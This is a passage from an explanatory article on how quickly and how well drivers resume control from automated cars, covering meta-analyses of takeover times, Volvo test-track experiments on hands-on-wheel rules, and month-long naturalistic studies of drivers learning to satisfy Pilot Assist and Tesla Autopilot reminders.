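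To find out what affected takeover time, the researchers used three methods. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as takeovers with and without a phone in the hand. Only one factor changes in such a comparison, so it can show cause and effect, but they had only 4 to 17 experiments for any one factor. They also looked for correlations across all 520 averages. This uses far more data, but it can make the effects of different factors hard to separate. For example, a laboratory that gives people phones may also give them more time to take over. Finally, they fitted a statistical model to all the averages. It estimated the effects of the factors together and allowed for some experiments producing slower times overall.

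The table gives the results of the paired comparisons and of the model, in seconds added to or taken off the average takeover time.

| Condition | Paired comparisons | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Ample time instead of little | +1.35 | +1.28 |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 | +0.56 |
| Visual task, no device in the hand | +0.29 | +0.20 |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 | +0.43 |
| Request includes sound | −1.41 | −0.51 |
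| Request includes vibration | −1.41 | −0.35 |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 | not included |

The two columns do not measure exactly the same thing. For example, the paired comparisons for sound and vibration use a purely visual request as the baseline, and they are based on five experiments or fewer.

The model works with the natural logarithm of the takeover time, so its effects multiply. Its starting case is a Level 3 car that issues an audible request to a driver busy with a visual task on a fixed screen, with a collision at most 8 seconds away. Adding the published coefficients for the constant, the automation level, the sound, the visual task and the urgency gives

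ln T = 1.062 + 0.285 − 0.213 + 0.098 − 0.466 ≈ 0.766, so T ≈ 2.15 s.

Holding a device adds 0.231 to the logarithm of takeover time, which multiplies the time by about 1.26. In the model, this adds 0.56 seconds to an urgent takeover, raising it to 2.71 seconds, and about 0.9 seconds to an unhurried one, which otherwise takes 3.43 seconds.

Holding a phone delays a takeover so much mainly because the driver has to put it down first. McDonald and colleagues describe how the driver looks for a safe place, moves the device there, and only then can reach for the wheel. Reading the same text on a mounted screen takes the eyes off the road but leaves the hands free. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not be allowed to use handheld devices where a takeover could be urgent. In Gold's experiment, holding the tablet made no significant difference, but 28 people may have been too few to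 reveal one.

Practice affects takeover time almost as much as the phone does. People were about a second faster the second time they took over, and McDonald and colleagues report that the gain shrinks with each further repetition. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through several conditions, so the overall mean of 2.72 seconds includes many takeovers by people who had just practiced. A driver who gets their first urgent request months after buying the car is likely to take longer.

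A takeover warning mainly needs to be noticeable to a driver who is looking elsewhere. For someone who is reading, a sound or a vibrating seat is harder to miss than a symbol on the dashboard. Further refinements achieve less. In one experiment cited by McDonald and colleagues, combining several kinds of signal saved 0.2 seconds compared with using one. Zhang and colleagues found no average benefit from signals that indicate where the hazard is, and they suggest that preparing and training drivers would help more than inventing new warnings.

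Age had no consistent effect on takeover time. Six experiments directly compared younger and older drivers, some with average ages as far apart as 20 and 70, and showed no clear difference. Across all the data, older groups were slightly slower, but they had also taken part in different kinds of experiment. The lack of a clear effect is surprising because simple reactions slow with age. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't need to, or by getting less absorbed in the side task. McDonald and colleagues also found conflicting results, including one experiment in which drivers over 60 were clearly slower, so we can't conclude that age makes no difference.

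### Why drivers with more time take longer

Zhang and colleagues cite two experiments to show how widely average takeover times vary. In one, participants who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In the other, participants given a 60-second countdown to take over took an average of 19.8 seconds. The difference reflects the conditions of the experiments rather than how quickly the participants could think.

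Zhang and colleagues explain the difference with Heikki Summala's distinction, drawn for ordinary braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors, adjust the seat and finish the sentence they are reading, but drivers who see a crashed car 5 seconds away do none of this. From experiments with time budgets of 3 to 30 seconds, McDonald and colleagues estimated that each extra second of budget adds about 0.27 seconds to the average takeover time. Raising the budget from 5 to 10 seconds would then make drivers 1.35 seconds slower to act but leave them 3.65 more seconds to act. McDonald and colleagues found a similar pattern in manual driving, where drivers also respond later when an emergency leaves them more time.

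Part of the effect comes from how researchers measure takeover time. If the obstacle is 5 seconds away, nobody can record a takeover time of 9 seconds, because the car will have hit it. The average also excludes participants who never react. Experiments with the shortest time budgets are therefore the most likely to leave the slowest drivers out of their averages.

The mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds summarises how people responded to the particular hazards, time budgets and side tasks that researchers chose, so it is not a fixed human limit. A carmaker that treats it as the time a driver needs, and sets its time budget a little higher, has misunderstood the figure.

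A 2025 meta-analysis of 51 studies shows how much the results of such summaries depend on which experiments they include and how they define their terms. It also found that longer time budgets went with longer takeover times, but by only 1.8% per extra second of budget, or about 0.05 seconds on a takeover of 2.7 seconds. Urgent requests went with takeover times 36.7% longer, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. Some of the conflict may arise because researchers define "urgent" differently.

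The two analyses also disagree about traffic. In the 51 studies, heavier traffic went with shorter takeover times, which the analysts attributed to drivers being more alert. McDonald and colleagues report a finding that might reconcile the results. In a set of pooled experiments, drivers were slowest at a medium density of about 16 vehicles per kilometre. Drivers can see at once that they can change lanes on an empty road or must brake in dense traffic, but at medium density they have to look for a gap and judge whether it is big enough.

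### Fast takeovers and good takeovers

A shorter takeover time does not always mean a better takeover. For example, one driver might look up from a film, see brake lights and brake hard after 1.2 seconds, forcing the lorry behind to brake hard too, even though the middle lane was free. Another might take 3 seconds but check the mirror and move smoothly into the middle lane.

Researchers therefore also measure takeover quality, meaning how safely and smoothly a person drives after resuming control. They record how hard the driver brakes or swerves, how close the car comes to a collision, how far it strays in its lane and whether it crashes. They have no standard set of measures, which makes results hard to combine. Of the 36 studies that Soares and colleagues reviewed, only eight reported how often people crashed.

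In studies that measured the quality of takeovers, shorter time budgets usually made it worse. McDonald and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with less time crashed more often, steered more erratically and braked more where they could have changed lanes. In the 51-study meta-analysis, shorter takeover times were associated with harsher acceleration, more wandering in the lane and somewhat more crashes. An urgent hazard makes a driver both react quickly and drive roughly, so this association does not mean that quick reactions cause crashes.

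Many experiments have found that a side task on a mounted screen, or one that only occupies the mind, hardly delays the driver's first input. But McDonald and colleagues report that people doing such tasks tend to come closer to a collision and control the car less steadily afterwards. A carmaker that tested its in-car games only by takeover time could therefore wrongly judge them harmless.

Two experiments from 2026 measured more than the driver's first input. In one, Azimi and colleagues had each participant take over for a pedestrian and for a crashed vehicle, with no side task, during a conversation and during a memory exercise. The hazard made much more difference than the task. Drivers responded faster and more steadily to the crash, while the pedestrian led to longer and more variable manoeuvres. Unlike a crashed car, a pedestrian can move, so the driver has to guess what they will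 do next. The small effect of the tasks is consistent with the findings about phones, because neither task occupies the hands.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, added a peppermint scent to an audible takeover request after 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving. Technical faults reduced the 54 planned takeovers to 33 usable ones, by 18 people. An experimenter released the scent by hand, either at the request or 3 seconds before it. Participants reported smelling it in 8 of 13 takeovers when it came with the sound, but in only 2 of 8 when it came earlier. The measures of response, safety and driver opinion gave mixed results, which Wang and colleagues offer only as ideas for further tests. The experiment illustrates a practical difficulty with any slow signal, since drivers notice a scent some time after the car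 releases it.

### The slowest driver in a hundred

An average takeover time is a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times vary more as their average rises (the correlation between mean and standard deviation was 0.82). This is consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, so most times are bunched at the fast end and a few are much longer.

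Here is an illustrative example, with round figures that do not come from any one experiment. Suppose takeover times are log-normal with a median of 2.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.4. The mean is then 2.7 seconds, about the same as in the 129 experiments. On a bell curve, the 99th percentile lies 2.326 standard deviations above the middle, so the corresponding takeover time is

2.5 × e^(0.4 × 2.326) ≈ 6.3 s.

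At 30 m/s, the car covers 75 m before the median driver acts and about 190 m before the driver at the 99th percentile does. In 100,000 takeovers, 1,000 would take even longer.

In the earlier example, the driver had 6 seconds before the car reached a slower lorry, assuming the car did not brake by itself. With this distribution, about 1 driver in 70 would not have touched the controls by then, and others would have started too late to avoid the lorry.

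The tail is also very sensitive to the spread. With a log standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.4, the median stays at 2.5 seconds but the 99th percentile rises to 8.0 seconds, during which the car travels 240 m. Many takeover experiments have no more than 20 or 30 participants, which is hardly enough to distinguish those two spreads.

Such a curve does not give a safe time budget. Drivers who get the 10 seconds that UN rules guarantee for a routine Level 3 request will respond more slowly than drivers who get 5, so a longer budget changes the curve. The curve also doesn't apply to a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues also decline to recommend a budget from their data, because crashes may come from extreme cases that experiments never record. Liang's Delft thesis, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets*, instead sets out to vary the budget with the driver and the situation. A car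 that detects its driver holding a phone could issue the request earlier, provided it can predict early enough that it will need one.

### What simulators cannot show

Participants in a simulator know that a crash can't hurt them. Zhang and colleagues point out that people who feel little risk may not hurry, so simulator times could be too long. On a real road, however, fear might make some drivers freeze or overreact. Zhang and colleagues think simulators probably get the direction of an effect right, such as the delay from a handheld phone, even if the number of seconds is wrong. They found no significant difference between simple and sophisticated simulators, but this is limited reassurance because crashes are harmless in both. Experiments in real cars can test the effect of real danger more directly, though they also have to protect participants.

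Simulator drives are also short. Gold's participants had been driving for about 14 minutes when the takeover request came, and Wang's for 20. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, summarises an argument by de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) that such sessions are too short for people to become bored or tired, to build the trust that comes from months without trouble, or to lose driving skill. McDonald and colleagues found the results of laboratory research on fatigue inconclusive. In several experiments, tired drivers took over about as quickly as alert ones, but they may not have been tired enough for fatigue to slow them.

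Participants also expect a takeover request. They have signed a consent form, practised with the controls and usually heard the request in advance. In the experiments Zhang and colleagues compared, people who could anticipate a request responded about half a second faster. Eriksson and Stanton's participants received a prompt at least every 45 seconds. A commuter whose car has driven the same motorway for six months without a request has much less reason to be ready for one. To find out how that commuter responds, researchers have to record drivers in their own cars, including takeovers the drivers start themselves.

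## Test-track experiments: do hands on the wheel help?

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel might help them respond sooner or better when partial automation reaches its limits, or it might keep their hands on the wheel without improving their response. Takeover times from simulators mostly can't answer this question, because they come from drivers who were allowed to look away until the car alerted them to take over. Researchers at Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg have tested drivers who had to supervise the car and received no such alert, using real cars on a test track and obstacles that are safe to hit.

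### Thirty minutes behind the same car

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, reports three experiments with 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automation. Each participant had to supervise a Volvo XC90 from the driver's seat while it steered itself and kept its distance behind another XC90, which a robot drove round a rural test track at up to 70 km/h. Two experimenters rode along, and there was no other traffic.

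After 30 minutes, participants came to an obstacle in the lane, either a balloon car or a full rubbish bag. They could glimpse it from a crest in the road more than 10 seconds before reaching it, but the lead car then hid it again. The lead car swerved round the obstacle when the participant's car was about 3 seconds, or 60 m, away from it.

In the first experiment, 30 people supervised the car with their hands off the wheel and got no reminders. All of them looked away for more than 2 seconds at least once, and 11 looked away for more than 8. One stared at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself this time, and only one person started steering before it did.

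In the other two experiments the car did not brake, so a participant who did nothing would hit the obstacle. The researchers also tried to make people supervise better. An experimenter in the back seat watched each participant's face on video and triggered a warning when they looked away for too long. The 16 people in the second experiment read a two-page manual about the car's limits. The 60 in the third had a half-hour lesson with videos, where they learned that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer round them. Half of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and got a written reminder after 5 seconds with their hands off and a sound after 10.

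The reminders kept people's eyes on the road. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the obstacle, participants in the first experiment were looking ahead 76% of the time, compared with 93% in the other two. Even so, 21 of the 76 people who had to act for themselves (28%) hit the obstacle, and they were looking at it when they did. Nine of the 30 people in the hands-on group crashed, seven of them with their hands on the wheel.

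### Waiting for the car to act

Victor and colleagues call the cause an expectation mismatch. The drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it, and by the time they realised it would not, they had no room left to avoid it. In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 people who crashed said they understood too late that they needed to act. One recalled thinking "no it might handle this". The researchers compare this to two players who each leave a ball for the other.

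All 16 had learned in advance that the car would not handle it, most of them between a day and two weeks earlier. Half an hour of smooth driving seems to have influenced them more than that lesson. Seeing the car make a mistake did not reliably undo drivers' trust in it either. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes, and six of the 16 participants did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag.

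The 28% does not estimate how often drivers would crash on a real road. A rubbish bag does little damage, and some of the drivers who hit it said that this was a controlled test and that a collision would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. The experiments are more useful for showing that a person can look straight at an obstacle, hold the wheel and still not steer.

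Attention to the road still mattered. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) cites a further analysis of the same drives, which found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Their eyes were on the road at the end, however.

### With and without the hands-on rule

Pipkorn and colleagues went back to the videos of the 76 drivers and marked when each one first looked surprised, touched the wheel and began to steer. They took the time of braking from the car's data. They used only the third experiment to isolate the effect of the hands-on rule, because both groups in it had the same teaching and the same reminders to watch the road.

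| | Hands-on rule (30 drivers) | No hands-on rule (30 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise (median) | 7.46 s before the obstacle | 7.62 s before |
| Start of steering (median) | 1.31 s before | 1.58 s before |
| Drivers who braked | 0 | 3 |
| Drivers who crashed | 9 | 7 |

Of the 30 drivers under the rule, 28 had a hand on the wheel 13.5 seconds before the obstacle, but this did not make them steer any sooner. The drivers without the rule started steering about a quarter of a second earlier, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

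The difference in crashes could also be due to chance. With 30 drivers in each group, a rough 95% interval for the effect of the rule runs from 16 percentage points fewer crashes to 29 points more. The experiment gives no sign that the rule helps, but it can't exclude a worthwhile benefit. An experiment of this size could fail to detect the effect even if the rule prevented a third of crashes.

The obstacle was also a poor test of whether a shorter reach to the wheel helps. A typical driver looked surprised more than 7 seconds before reaching the obstacle and steered less than 2 seconds before it. Anyone whose hands were in their lap had several seconds to move them, and all 55 drivers who avoided the obstacle had a hand on the wheel at least a second before they reached it. Of the drivers who crashed, only about two thirds ever touched the wheel and about half tried to steer, so something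 other than the reach slowed them.

Crashing was much more closely related to drivers' trust in the car than to the position of their hands. After the drive, participants rated how far they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. Of the 46 drivers with high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 with low trust did. The median low-trust driver began steering 1.91 seconds before the obstacle, and the median high-trust driver 1.10 seconds before. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers judge danger partly by how fast an object grows in their field of view, and that someone who expects the car to brake will let the object grow for longer before acting. They also warn that participants knew whether they had crashed when they gave their ratings, which may have affected their answers.

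The type of obstacle had a similar effect to the early glimpse. People looked surprised 2 seconds sooner when the obstacle was the balloon car, which is much larger than a rubbish bag, but they did not steer significantly sooner.

### The same obstacle after a takeover request

The next experiment changed who was responsible for driving. In *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) put another 48 Volvo employees through the same staged event, in which a robot-driven lead car swerved round the balloon car after half an hour. Fifteen used adaptive cruise control, which managed the speed while they steered. The other 33 believed that the car was driving itself and were free to read or use a phone, but a hidden driver was operating a second set of controls in the back seat (a Wizard-of-Oz experiment).

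These 33 people received a takeover request either 9 or 18 seconds before the obstacle. Even the 9-second request came about 6 seconds before the lead car swerved. The researchers chose that margin because drivers in an earlier track study, *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues), had needed up to 6 seconds to switch off a similar system.

| | Cruise control | Request at 9 s | Request at 18 s |
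|---|---|---|---|
| Hand on the wheel after the request (mean) | no request | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| Automation switched off after the request (mean) | no request | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Noticed the obstacle before the lead car swerved | 15 of 15 | 6 of 17 | 12 of 16 |
| Start of steering before the obstacle (mean) | 2.8 s | 2.5 s | 3.2 s |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the 33 participants had a hand on the wheel when the takeover request came, yet all avoided the obstacle. Many had been reading or looking at a screen, and they did better than people who had spent half an hour supervising the car. The request signalled that they now had to drive, and 32 of the 33 said afterwards they had understood they had to act.

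All 15 drivers in the cruise control group got past the obstacle, even though they got no warning. If each had run the same 28% risk as the supervising drivers, the chance of that result would have been less than 1%. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the 2018 and 2022 experiments. But it suggests that steering a car keeps drivers more engaged than resting their hands on a wheel that steers itself. Pipkorn and colleagues had already proposed in 2021 that drivers may need to apply a certain amount of force to the wheel, not merely touch it.

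An earlier request didn't make people reach for the wheel any sooner or later, so the extra 9 seconds went almost entirely to looking around and planning. This differs from simulator experiments in which drivers with more time took longer to respond. Those drivers could usually take over just by braking or steering, while the drivers on the track first had to hold down two buttons. Three people who got the early request needed 10 seconds or more to switch the automation off. One had both feet up on the seat and had to put away a phone and a notebook. With the later request, these three would probably have acted too late or crashed.

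### Hands back before eyes

Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, found that drivers' hands were a poor guide to where they were looking. They used the same kind of car, with a hidden driver, in ordinary traffic at 70 to 80 km/h on a public ring road in Gothenburg. Thirty Volvo employees each received four takeover requests, each after four to six minutes of automation.

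When the request came, 37% of the drivers' gaze was on the road. One second later this fell to 8%, because the request included a message on the instrument display and people looked down to read it. Their gaze took about 15 seconds to return to the level of ordinary manual driving, a little over 70% on the road. Drivers did not clearly improve over four requests in an hour. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest showing the message in a head-up display, projected in the driver's view of the road, but they add that a driver might look at the message without taking in the traffic behind it.

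*Driver Response to Take-Over Requests in Real Traffic* (2023), which also covers 30 drivers with four requests each, reports that in 72% of takeovers the driver looked at the instrument display before putting their hands on the wheel and a foot on the accelerator. Everyone had switched off the automation within 10 seconds. A driver can therefore be holding the wheel, with the automation off and full responsibility for the car, while still looking at the road much less than a manual driver would.

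### When the car steers the wrong way

A hand already on the wheel ought to help most when the car makes a steering error, which may not give the driver the time to decide that an obstacle in the lane does. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side. If it drifts sideways at 0.7 m/s, it reaches the line in 1.2 seconds. If the driver responds half a second sooner by not having to reach for the wheel, the car drifts 35 cm less.

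In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues at BMW tested how drivers respond to such errors on a motorway in Phoenix, Arizona. Twenty people drove hands-free at about 65 to 70 mph while a safety driver in the passenger seat twice made the car drift towards the hard shoulder, first with an urgent warning and then without one. In the 18 drives with usable video, people took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds to respond, and they began steering almost as soon as they touched the wheel. They responded faster with the warning, even though they had already had some practice by the second drift.

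Every driver brought the car back, but several put a wheel over the line first, and some steered so hard that the safety driver helped steady the car. Witt and colleagues triggered a drift only when the driver was attentive and the shoulder was clear, so the results show what hands-free drivers can do at their best. The experiment had no hands-on group, so it cannot show how much time a hand on the wheel would have saved.

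In interviews afterwards, seven of the 11 newcomers to partial automation and one of the seven regular users said the car was responsible for the driving. All eight had still grabbed the wheel. A sudden sideways movement seems to prompt even people who have misunderstood their role to act, whereas a slowly approaching obstacle gives them time to wait for the car to respond. That may be why all the BMW drivers responded while a quarter of the Volvo drivers crashed, although six of 16 people did nothing during the slower drift on the Volvo track.

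Some direct evidence supports hands-on rules in this situation. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which the car required drivers to hold the wheel if they had ignored reminders to watch the road. More of these drivers then dealt successfully with an unannounced lane drift. Because the car made this demand only after drivers ignored reminders, it may have worked by getting them to take the earlier reminders seriously.

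### The case for a hands-on rule

Besides having a shorter reach, a driver with a hand on the wheel can feel the car begin to turn wrongly and may resist by reflex. Typing on a phone is also harder with one hand on the wheel than with none. A rule to keep hands on the wheel is easy to understand and check, because drivers always know whether they are holding it and a cheap sensor can usually detect it. A rule to "stay attentive" is less clear, since attention is hard for the driver to judge and for the car to measure.

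The ease of checking is also the rule's main weakness, because it can give false reassurance. Most of the hands-on drivers who hit the obstacle on the Volvo track would have passed a wheel-sensor check. A manufacturer that took this as proof of supervision would have wrongly concluded that these drivers were supervising the car.

The German car industry's association, the VDA, has argued from research it commissioned that the hands-on rule is unnecessary if a camera checks the driver's gaze. Its report *Level 2 hands-off* (2023) describes a project by the engineering firm fka, with two universities, that included drives around Munich and four simulator experiments. Drivers using hands-free systems watched the road at least as much as those using hands-on systems, and took no longer to intervene when the system reached a limit.

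The association's members want to sell hands-free systems, so the comparison needs a close look. The hands-free systems monitored the driver's gaze and the hands-on systems monitored the hands, so two things changed at once. The results are good evidence that a gaze camera can make up for having hands off the wheel, but they don't show whether drivers would do better still with both checks, which is the comparison that matters for cars that already have a camera. The third Volvo experiment tested this and found no benefit from adding the hands-on rule, but it had only 60 drivers and the hazards were straight ahead.

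In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers using hands-free automation made their first manoeuvre later than manual drivers and with less time to collision. Either the free hands or the automation itself could have caused the delay, so comparisons with manual driving don't show whether keeping hands on the wheel helps.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) describes real-vehicle experiments like these as small and scripted. The participants in the Volvo experiment all worked for Volvo, which may have raised their trust in the car, and each met the main obstacle only once. Staging a more convincing hazard would have put people in danger.

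On this evidence, a hands-on rule is a reasonable precaution in a car that might suddenly steer the wrong way, but a weak one when the driver expects the car to stop for whatever is ahead. Its value also depends on how people comply with it. Drivers quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* describe "nudging" the wheel to satisfy the car. One sometimes forgot to do this while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the system beeped and switched itself off. Another found it hard to show the car that they were holding the wheel without nudging it too firmly and disengaging Autopilot by accident. For these drivers, proving that their hands were on the wheel had become a separate chore that they could do without looking at the road.

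## Month-long studies and owner surveys of hands and attention

Drivers who say they nudge the wheel to satisfy the car's check for hands on the wheel may misremember what they do. Naturalistic studies record it directly. Researchers fit cameras to a car, lend it to someone for a few weeks and ask them to drive as they normally would. Much of this work on partial automation comes from the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), often together with the insurers' research body IIHS.

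### Turning cabin video into numbers

The cameras typically film the driver's face, hands and lap, the dashboard and the road ahead, while a recorder logs the speed and whether the automation is on. People then label the film. In *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), trained coders labelled where drivers looked, how many hands they had on the wheel and what else they were doing, frame by frame at 30 frames a second. A second coder reviewed 30% of the segments.

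Some of the labels are judgement calls. These coders counted a hand as on the wheel if it touched the rim, even if it had no real control. They also couldn't tell whether a driver looking at Tesla's central screen was checking the speed or choosing a song, so they counted every such glance as related to driving, which probably makes the drivers seem more attentive than they were. They couldn't code the driver's gaze in about a third of cases because of darkness, sunglasses and other problems.

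Researchers often report the results as odds, meaning the share of time a driver spends doing something divided by the share spent not doing it. In one group of Volvo drivers, side tasks took up 24.7% of the time with partial automation and 9.6% in manual driving. The odds are 24.7 ÷ 75.3 = 0.33 and 9.6 ÷ 90.4 = 0.11, so the odds ratio is about 3.1, but the share of time spent on side tasks was only about two and a half times as high with automation. For rare behaviour, such as taking both hands off the wheel, the two ratios are almost the same.

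Adaptive cruise control manages only speed, so comparing partial automation with it, as well as with manual driving, helps show what automated steering adds.

### Four weeks with Volvo's Pilot Assist

For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent two 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 Boston-area drivers for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a hands-on system with a torque sensor in the wheel. Volvo dealers updated its software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into group A (10 drivers, before both updates), group B (10, between them) and group C (9, after both). They analysed 139 hours of driving above 25 mph on motorway-type roads.

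The side tasks in the table are those that occupy the hands and usually the eyes, such as using a phone or the car's screen, eating, and grooming.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side tasks in manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Side tasks with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Side tasks in manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
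| Side tasks with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Both hands off with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Both hands off with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 6.2% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

In the first fortnight, groups A and B did fewer side tasks under Pilot Assist than in manual driving. In the second, their odds of doing a side task with Pilot Assist were 3.3 and 4.4 times as high as in the first, although group A's rise could be due to chance. Group C spent about a third of its Pilot Assist time on side tasks from the start, roughly twice its share in manual driving. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) states that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it, which is true of the second fortnight but was true only of group C in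 the first.

The software updates may not explain why group C was different. The researchers had also begun to recruit people who drove at least 100 miles a week on highways, and they had changed the training. Groups A and B heard mostly about how the system worked and its limitations, while group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. The study can't separate these influences. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that people who spend a lot of time on the roads where the system works well may relax sooner.

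Group C's 33.7% includes time spent holding a phone, the group's most common side task overall, and pressing buttons on the steering wheel, which may sometimes have been to adjust the automation. It therefore doesn't measure how long drivers had their eyes off the road. They spent less than 1% of their Pilot Assist time typing on a phone or otherwise manipulating it. Group B hardly touched electronics in the second fortnight, and its increase came almost entirely from activities like eating and grooming.

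Drivers rarely took both hands off the wheel, but they did so much more often with Pilot Assist than without it. In the second fortnight, group A's odds of doing so were 17.4 times as high as in manual driving. The 95% interval is wide (3.4 to 88) because the film shows less than four minutes of hands-off driving, 6.2% of one hour. Group C's odds were 8 to 11 times as high, but its drivers let go for only about 4 seconds at a time, compared with 11 seconds for group A in the second fortnight. Volvo's second update had introduced more insistent reminders, which may have shortened group C's hands-off spells.

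IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) first reported, from an earlier analysis of group A, that drivers were 12 times as likely to let go of the wheel with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. IIHS then found mistakes in the video coding and had all the Volvo footage recoded, which raised the figure to 17. Its correction describes 17 as the increase since the start of the month, but according to Reagan and colleagues, 17 is the comparison with manual driving, and the odds rose 9.6-fold from the first two weeks to the next two.

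With cruise control alone, the effects were smaller and less consistent. In the second fortnight, group A did fewer side tasks with cruise control than in manual driving, group B did more, and group C showed little difference. Automated steering seems to matter more than automated speed control, as one might expect, since steering keeps the hands busy.

The increases in groups A and B are based on very little driving. Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a combined 36 minutes in the second fortnight and spent about nine of those minutes on side tasks. One or two long episodes, such as eating breakfast, could account for much of that time. The researchers also suggest that some cautious drivers tried the system and chose to stop using it. The later film would then show mainly the drivers who liked it, so the group could look more distracted even if nobody's habits had changed. Group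 C's result is more reliable because its drivers used Pilot Assist for 26 hours.

### How Tesla drivers learned the reminders

Mueller and colleagues lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation. At the time, the car's Autopilot system monitored the driver only through steering torque and did not use the cabin camera for this.

When the sensor detected no turning force for a while, the car displayed a message to apply a slight force, with a flashing blue light and no sound. If the driver did nothing for up to 15 seconds, the car added a tone, and then a double tone. As a last resort, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The car sometimes skipped some of these steps.

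Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 reminders, or about one every 3 miles. They ended 98% of the reminders at the silent stage, which lasted 3.07 seconds on average. IIHS's statement that drivers typically responded in about three seconds comes from this average. Drivers whose hands were off the wheel when the reminder began took 2.6 seconds to touch the wheel. Neither figure is a takeover time, since the drivers only had to trigger a sensor and had no hazard to deal with.

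In about half the cases that coders could judge, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the reminder appeared. Drivers also had a hand on the wheel in eight of the nine lockouts in which their hands were visible. Drivers usually ended a reminder by nudging the wheel, but in 126 cases they did so with a knee or another part of the body, and in 554 they turned a small dial on the wheel instead. A driver can therefore fail a torque sensor's check while holding the wheel and watching the road, or pass it by steering with a knee while reading a phone.

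The drivers soon learned how the system worked. Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while reminders that escalated past the first stage fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Around the reminders, the share of time they spent looking away from the road rose by 9 percentage points, as did the share they spent doing things unrelated to driving.

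The share of reminders that began with a hand on the wheel fell from 80% in the first week to 43% in the fourth. By then, most reminders went to people who had let go and were waiting to be told to touch the wheel again. If the footage that coders could not use was similar to the rest, reminders with the hands off rose from roughly 170 to 630 a week, while those with a hand on fell from about 660 to 480.

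Mueller and colleagues describe this as learning to find "windows of opportunity" for other activities. They also find it partly encouraging, because drivers who can learn lax rules can presumably learn strict ones. They suggest earlier reminders, faster escalation, and perhaps a system that accounts for how many reminders a driver has already had on that trip.

The reminders also distracted drivers, who looked down at the screen to read them. Drivers looked at the road or mirrors 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. The takeover messages in Volvo's Gothenburg experiments distracted drivers in the same way. A driver who was already watching the traffic with one hand on the wheel would have been safer without the interruption.

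Locking drivers out of Autopilot, the harshest measure, seemed to work, though mostly on one person. Four drivers caused 16 lockouts, and one driver caused 12 of those. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. Three of the four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, two of them within 2 seconds, so they had either missed the message or not understood it.

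The researchers coded only the reminders and the 10 seconds before and after each one, so they can't say whether drivers paid less attention over whole trips. More frequent but shorter lapses could increase or reduce total inattention. Some drivers also had far more reminders than others, and all the drivers were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as to Autopilot.

### From wheel torque to cameras

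Tesla now checks more than wheel torque, although the published dates for the change are not quite consistent. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) states that Autopilot has used a driver-facing camera since 2021. Mueller and colleagues report that the camera was not used to monitor the drivers in their study, whose cars ran software from both 2021 and 2022. In the US, the car now also tracks the driver's eyes and head, so drivers today are monitored differently from the 14 in the trial.

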